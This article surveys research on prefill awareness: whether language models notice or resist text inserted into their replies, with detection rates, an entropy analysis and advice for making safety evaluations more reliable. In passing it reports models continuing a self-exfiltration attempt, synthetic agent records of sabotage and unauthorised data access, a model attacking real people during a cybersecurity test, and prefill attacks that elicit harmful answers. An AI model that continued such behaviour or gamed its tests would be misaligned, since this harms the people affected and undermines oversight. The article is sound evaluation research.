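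The risk that a model will continue a harmful action can be separate from the risk that it will start one. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 generally continued an attempt to copy itself out of the company's control once it believed it had begun one.

A prefilled test can make a model look more dangerous or less dangerous than it is. The model may look more dangerous because it continues text that it would rarely or never write itself. Suppose it continues 40% of the inserted beginnings but writes such a beginning itself only once in 10,000 runs. Without prefilling, it would start and continue such text in about four runs in 100,000, if it continues its own beginnings as often as inserted ones.

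The model may also recognise the prefilled text as foreign and look safer than it is. Suppose it continues 40% of the harmful actions it treats as its own, but only 5% of those it recognises as someone else's. If it recognises 80% of the prefills as foreign, the test will measure a continuation rate of 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%, rather than 40%.

### A test with harmless preferences

A model that rejects a harmful prefill may be refusing the harmful content, whether or not it recognizes that it didn't write the text. To measure prefill awareness separately from refusal, Wang and colleagues used harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They worded each of 1,527 questions in seven ways and kept those that the tested model answered the same way every time. For Claude Opus 4.5, that left 652 questions.

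The tested model then wrote, to order, a text that favoured one of the two options. The researchers inserted this text in one of three places:

- in the reasoning, breaking off in mid-sentence
- at the start of the answer, as an unfinished sentence of 15 to 30 words
- in an earlier turn, as a complete answer, after which the user asked for a final choice

With Claude, the "reasoning" was visible text in the reply, marked with a reasoning tag, and not the model's real reasoning stage.

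The researchers measured detection and resistance separately. For detection, they asked the model afterwards whether any of its earlier text had been inserted, and required an immediate answer of "me" or "not me". For resistance, they used GPT-5 to judge whether the model's final position went against the inserted text. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.5 when the text opposed its usual preference.

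| Place of the inserted text | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted without detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never flagged an unaltered reply as tampered with. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected far more insertions, including 89% of those in the reasoning and 66% of those at the start of the answer, but it also flagged a few unaltered replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 detected almost no insertions.

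The wording of the question made a large difference. Opus 4.5 detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning under the strongest questioning, but fewer when the question didn't mention prefill attacks. The 9–35% detection rates are therefore well below what the model can do. However, the 95% rate doesn't show that it would notice an insertion if nobody had raised the possibility.

### Detection without resistance, and the reverse

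Across all eight models, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08. Opus 4.5 usually followed an inserted opening even when it could later identify the opening as text it hadn't written. When the inserted text was an earlier turn, the model more often changed its answer without detecting the insertion.

One reason is that resistance and detection depend on different features of the text. When the inserted text opposed Opus 4.5's preference instead of supporting it, the odds of resistance were 32 times higher, but the odds of detection were only 1.7 times higher. Part of the effect on resistance comes from how resistance is measured, because a model that ignored the inserted text and always gave its usual answer would count as resisting every opposing text and no supporting one.

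Wang and colleagues also had other models rephrase the inserted text without changing its argument. Rephrasing multiplied Opus 4.5's odds of detecting the text by 4.7 but had little effect on resistance. For Gemini 3 Flash, rephrasing made no difference to detection, but the direction of the argument did.

Most resistance in this experiment therefore looks like a return to a stable preference, which doesn't require the model to recognise that it didn't write the text. But suspicion can change behaviour. When the system prompt warned Opus 4.5 about prefills, resistance to opposing text rose by 17 to 45 percentage points and detection by 24 to 28. The warning also made the model more likely to abandon some answers that were its own.

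### What gives the text away

The researchers let Opus 4.5 explain its suspicions and had another Claude model sort the explanations. For text at the start of an answer, 77% of the explanations mentioned an unfamiliar style, and 57% mentioned claims Claude would not normally make, such as having tasted a snack. For insertions in the reasoning, 97% mentioned an unusual structure, mainly the visible reasoning tag. The tag can't fully account for the suspicions, since untampered replies in the same condition also contained it.

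For answers inserted in earlier turns, half of the explanations mentioned a contradiction with the final answer. That contradiction exists only because the model changed its answer, so in these cases resisting the inserted answer may have led the model to detect it, instead of the other way round.

In another experiment, the researchers gave the tested model five of its own ordinary answers to imitate in style when it wrote the text for insertion. Opus 4.5's detection rates in the three places then fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%. Since the same model had written both versions, it was noticing that text written to order differed from its usual replies, not recognising its own authorship. Resistance also fell, but by less.

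Models that seem unable to detect prefills may detect them when the difference in style is larger. Gemma 3 27B detected 33% of texts rewritten as pirate talk and 96% of texts in a cute internet dialect full of invented spellings. DeepSeek V3 detected only 0% of the pirate texts and 7.5% of the dialect texts.

### Harmful text and the missing control

Because safety tests use more serious material, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 331 questions about ethics and about statements expressing, for example, a desire for power. With text inserted in the reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 49% to 87%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on inserted and genuine text, fell from 67% to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

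When the model objected openly, it criticised the question or described the inserted answer as its own mistake, but it almost never identified the text as someone else's. In this experiment, at least, very strong resistance did not depend on the model saying that the text was foreign.

The researchers' most realistic test used 500 artificial records of AI agents misbehaving, for example by sabotaging research or accessing data without permission. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the records, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked them for realism over several rounds of revision. The researchers cut each record just before a harmful step in the last quarter of the record and let the tested model write the next message.

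GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the harmful behaviour in about 94% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, compared with 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Most models openly acknowledged what had gone wrong in less than 10% of cases. Opus 4.5 did so most often, in about 48%.

Newer models may do better because they are more inclined to correct misbehaviour or better at recognising it. They may also have noticed the prefill or realised that they were in a test. When the researchers later asked Opus 4.5 whether the earlier messages were its own, it said no for 88% of the records.

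The 88% figure has no control to give a false positive rate, because that would have required records of serious misbehaviour that Opus 4.5 had produced itself, and these are hard to obtain. A model that disowned anything harmful, prefilled or not, would score just as well. The question also raised the possibility of a prefill attack and came after the model had written its next message, so the answer doesn't show what influenced that message.

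### Task success and hidden tags

Models can produce harmless records in large numbers, which allows a proper control. Wang and colleagues had six models fix software bugs, carry out office tasks and chat with simulated users. They then showed each model records of its own work and other models' work.

No model was good at this in every setting. With the basic question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on the software records and 52% on the chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41% on the software records and 74% on the chats. Letting Opus 4.5 reason before answering, which had helped a lot with preferences, lowered its software score to 52%.

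Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were also more likely to claim a software record as their own if the fix had worked. In one case, Gemini claimed to remember the whole thought process behind a repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 instead disowned nearly all the software records, including most of its own successes. If an evaluator's records from other models contain more failures than the model's own records, a model that tends to claim successes can appear to recognize its own work.

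The testing software introduced another clue. When Inspect, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute, reloaded saved messages from GPT-5.2, it could add tags containing an identifier. The tags were invisible in Inspect's viewer, but the tested model received them. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence of tampering. On chat records, it attributed the messages to someone else 34% of the time with the tags and 10% without them. Researchers who looked only at the viewer could have mistaken the higher rate for an ability to recognize its own writing.

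A further experiment gave 14 models the same 198 conversations, with one assistant turn either left alone or replaced by another model's text. The best model, Opus 4.6, rated a randomly chosen replaced turn as more suspicious than a randomly chosen original one about 80% of the time. But the original turns came from public datasets, not from the tested models, so this measures whether a model can spot a turn that doesn't match its surroundings. When simply asked to continue the conversation, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies.

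### How models react to their own text

A model can also react to a prefill in ways that its words don't reveal. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this with entropy, which describes how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −(the sum over tokens of p × log p)

Entropy is zero when the model is certain. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69 nats.

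Five instruction-trained models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then processed all five sets of answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B did not show this difference. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, it first appeared after supervised training, and only for text in the assistant's turn.

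Part of the explanation is how expected each token is. A token's surprise, S, is −log p, so one with a probability of 5% has a surprise of about 3 nats. G. and Lindsey found an approximately linear relationship between surprise and the change in entropy at the next step:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

Here H and H′ are the entropies before and after the model receives the token, and a and β are fitted constants. If H is 1 nat, the 5% token has an excess surprise of about 2 and raises the entropy, while a 90% token has an excess of about −0.9 and lowers it. When a model samples its own text, surprise equals entropy on average. An outside author has no reason to choose tokens the model assigns high probability, so a prefill is often more surprising than the model's own text. The researchers also changed the model's internal representation of surprise directly, and its entropy rose or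 fell accordingly.

A prefill can also conflict with a model's plan. When asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, Llama 3.1 70B tended to settle on the same food each time before writing anything. With the prefill "Haggis is", which the model had originally written, its entropy over the next few hundred tokens was higher after this prompt than after one that asked about haggis, while the base model's entropy was lower.

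These changes show that a model can be less certain after a prefill, not that it becomes safer or more harmful.

### Whether a model accepts forced text as intended

G. and Lindsey also asked Llama directly whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. On five topics where short prefills reliably aroused suspicion, it gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. They then replaced the stored information from the general prompt with that from a prompt naming the prefilled topic, such as haggis, as if the user had asked about it. The probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. The reverse swap could make the model report a prefill that had never happened.

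The model compared its answer with what it had apparently planned to write, and accepted forced text that matched the altered plan. The replacement worked even when the researchers made it just before the verdict. The part of the change involving surprise and entropy did not affect the verdict. Llama's explicit reports therefore used a different mechanism from its automatic reaction to surprising text. This is another reason not to treat an answer of "me" or "not me" as a measure of everything a prefill does.

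Such reports can have a simpler source when the text is harmful. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) used prefills to make ten open-weight models answer harmful requests, then asked them a question from Lindsey's earlier introspection experiments: "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" On average, the models said they had intended 25.3% of their answers to requests they would have refused without the prefill.

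The models mostly explained their denials by citing safety or refusal. Removing the internal refusal direction from six models almost eliminated the difference between how often they claimed forced and natural replies as their own. Removing a random direction often reduced the difference too, so refusal may not be its only source. But a model can evidently deny writing a harmful reply because the content is unacceptable, without any record of which tokens someone else chose. This could also explain much of the 88% for Opus 4.5.

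The answers also depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether anyone had tampered with the response, the three largest Qwen models almost always said no, with or without a prefill. Training improved the models' answers about intention but not about tampering. In most models, the training also made prefill attacks more successful.

### Prefills in company and government tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an automated audit in which one model tests another over about 2,400 conversations. The auditor can write turns for the tested model. One score, "full-turn prefill susceptibility", measures harmful behaviour after the auditor has inserted complete harmful turns. Opus 4.6 was slightly less susceptible than Opus 4.5.

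Anthropic told the auditor to use fewer unfinished turns because outside customers can no longer prefill them. This makes the audit more like real use. It may also make the insertions harder to detect, since Opus 4.5 detected complete earlier turns least often in the preference test. But a better score could mean either that Opus 4.6 corrects its own misbehaviour more reliably or that it better recognises misbehaviour that is not its own.

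How often a model mentions being tested is a poor measure of how well it can recognize a test. The UK AI Security Institute, whose findings appear in the same document, tested whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage safety research. The model mentioned being in a test in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when asked which of two conversations was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5.

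Later evidence concerns models' general awareness of being tested, and a prefill is only one possible clue. A November post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of that model's audit transcripts, a judge model linked internal signs of test awareness to a specific choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how much, or in which direction, test awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell how far to adjust the other safety scores.

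Bad behaviour remains informative even when a model suspects it is being tested. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity test. In reconstructions, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model believed it was in a simulation. The same advice applies to a model that continues a harmful prefill it recognises, although the evaluator still has to ask whether the model would ever have started the harmful behaviour without the prefill.

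### Making prefilled tests more reliable

The most direct remedy is to sample the beginning from the model under test. The evaluator runs the model many times without inserting anything, keeps the runs in which it starts to misbehave, cuts them at that point and samples new continuations. The model has then generated all the text it continues, and the frequency of such runs shows how rare the behaviour is. These runs also provide the control missing from the 88% figure. For behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs, though, this method requires the large number of runs that prefilling was meant to avoid.

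A method that takes fewer resources is to have the tested model write the prefill, with several of its normal replies as examples. Just telling it to write a prefill is not enough, since Opus 4.5 detected 9–35% of prefills made that way. An evaluator who needs to change only part of a model's reasoning can also use Macar and colleagues' method of resampling sentences, which gave different results from hand-written edits.

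Evaluators can ask the model whether text was prefilled in a separate copy of each conversation, so that the question can't influence the behaviour they are testing. They need both altered and unaltered conversations, with similar tasks and success rates, and more than one wording of the question. They should also inspect the exact text sent to the model, because a viewer may hide tags that the model receives.

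An evaluator can estimate how much recognition affects the result by testing two versions of the same harmful beginning, one in the model's normal style and one that the model easily recognizes as prefilled. If the model continues the first version 30% of the time and the second 12% of the time, the lower figure probably makes the model look safer than it is. The comparison is imperfect because text in the model's own style may also be more persuasive. In the preference test, imitating Opus 4.5's normal answers almost eliminated detection but reduced resistance much less, so most of its resistance would have remained in such a test.
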